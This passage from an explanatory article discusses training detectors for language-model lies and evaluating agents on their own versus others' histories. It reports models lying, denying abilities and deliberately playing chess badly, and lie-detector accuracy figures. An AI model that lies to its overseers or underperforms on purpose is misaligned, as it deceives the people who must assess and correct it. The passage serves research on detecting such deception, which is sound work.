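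The study measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where guessing gives 0.5. On the kinds of lie in the training data, this chance rose from 0.60 before training to 0.95 afterwards. On new kinds it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied. Training on on-policy lies was therefore not enough to solve the problem. The study did not compare these detectors with matched ones trained on off-policy lies, so on-policy data might still help somewhat.

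Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors transferred best between similar settings. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help detect lies in role-play. The labels were also uncertain, because about a quarter changed when the judging model reviewed them, and a model playing a spokesperson may be acting rather than lying.

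A lie detector that only reads transcripts does not affect which transcripts it reads next, so its errors cannot compound as a driver's can. It can still fail on kinds of lie that are missing from its training data. On-policy data describe the model's behaviour only in the settings where researchers collected them, and the model may tell a different kind of lie in a new setting.

### How strongly the agent shapes its later inputs

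For agents that do act, the error from using another agent's histories seems to depend on how much the agent's own choices shape its later input. In a chat, the user writes every other message, and a replay forecast covers only one reply. Moving from the previous model's conversations to GPT-5.4's own changed the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. A driving program determines every later view of the road, and at the junctions, garage's plans left the corridor four to six times as often from its own positions as from the human's. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the contrast between straight roads and turns suggests that the chance to recover also matters.

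Researchers can measure this effect for their own task by running the same agent on both sets of histories, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 and Gao and colleagues did with garage. If the results are close, researchers can use recordings for much of their routine testing, although they may need to repeat the comparison for a new version of the agent.
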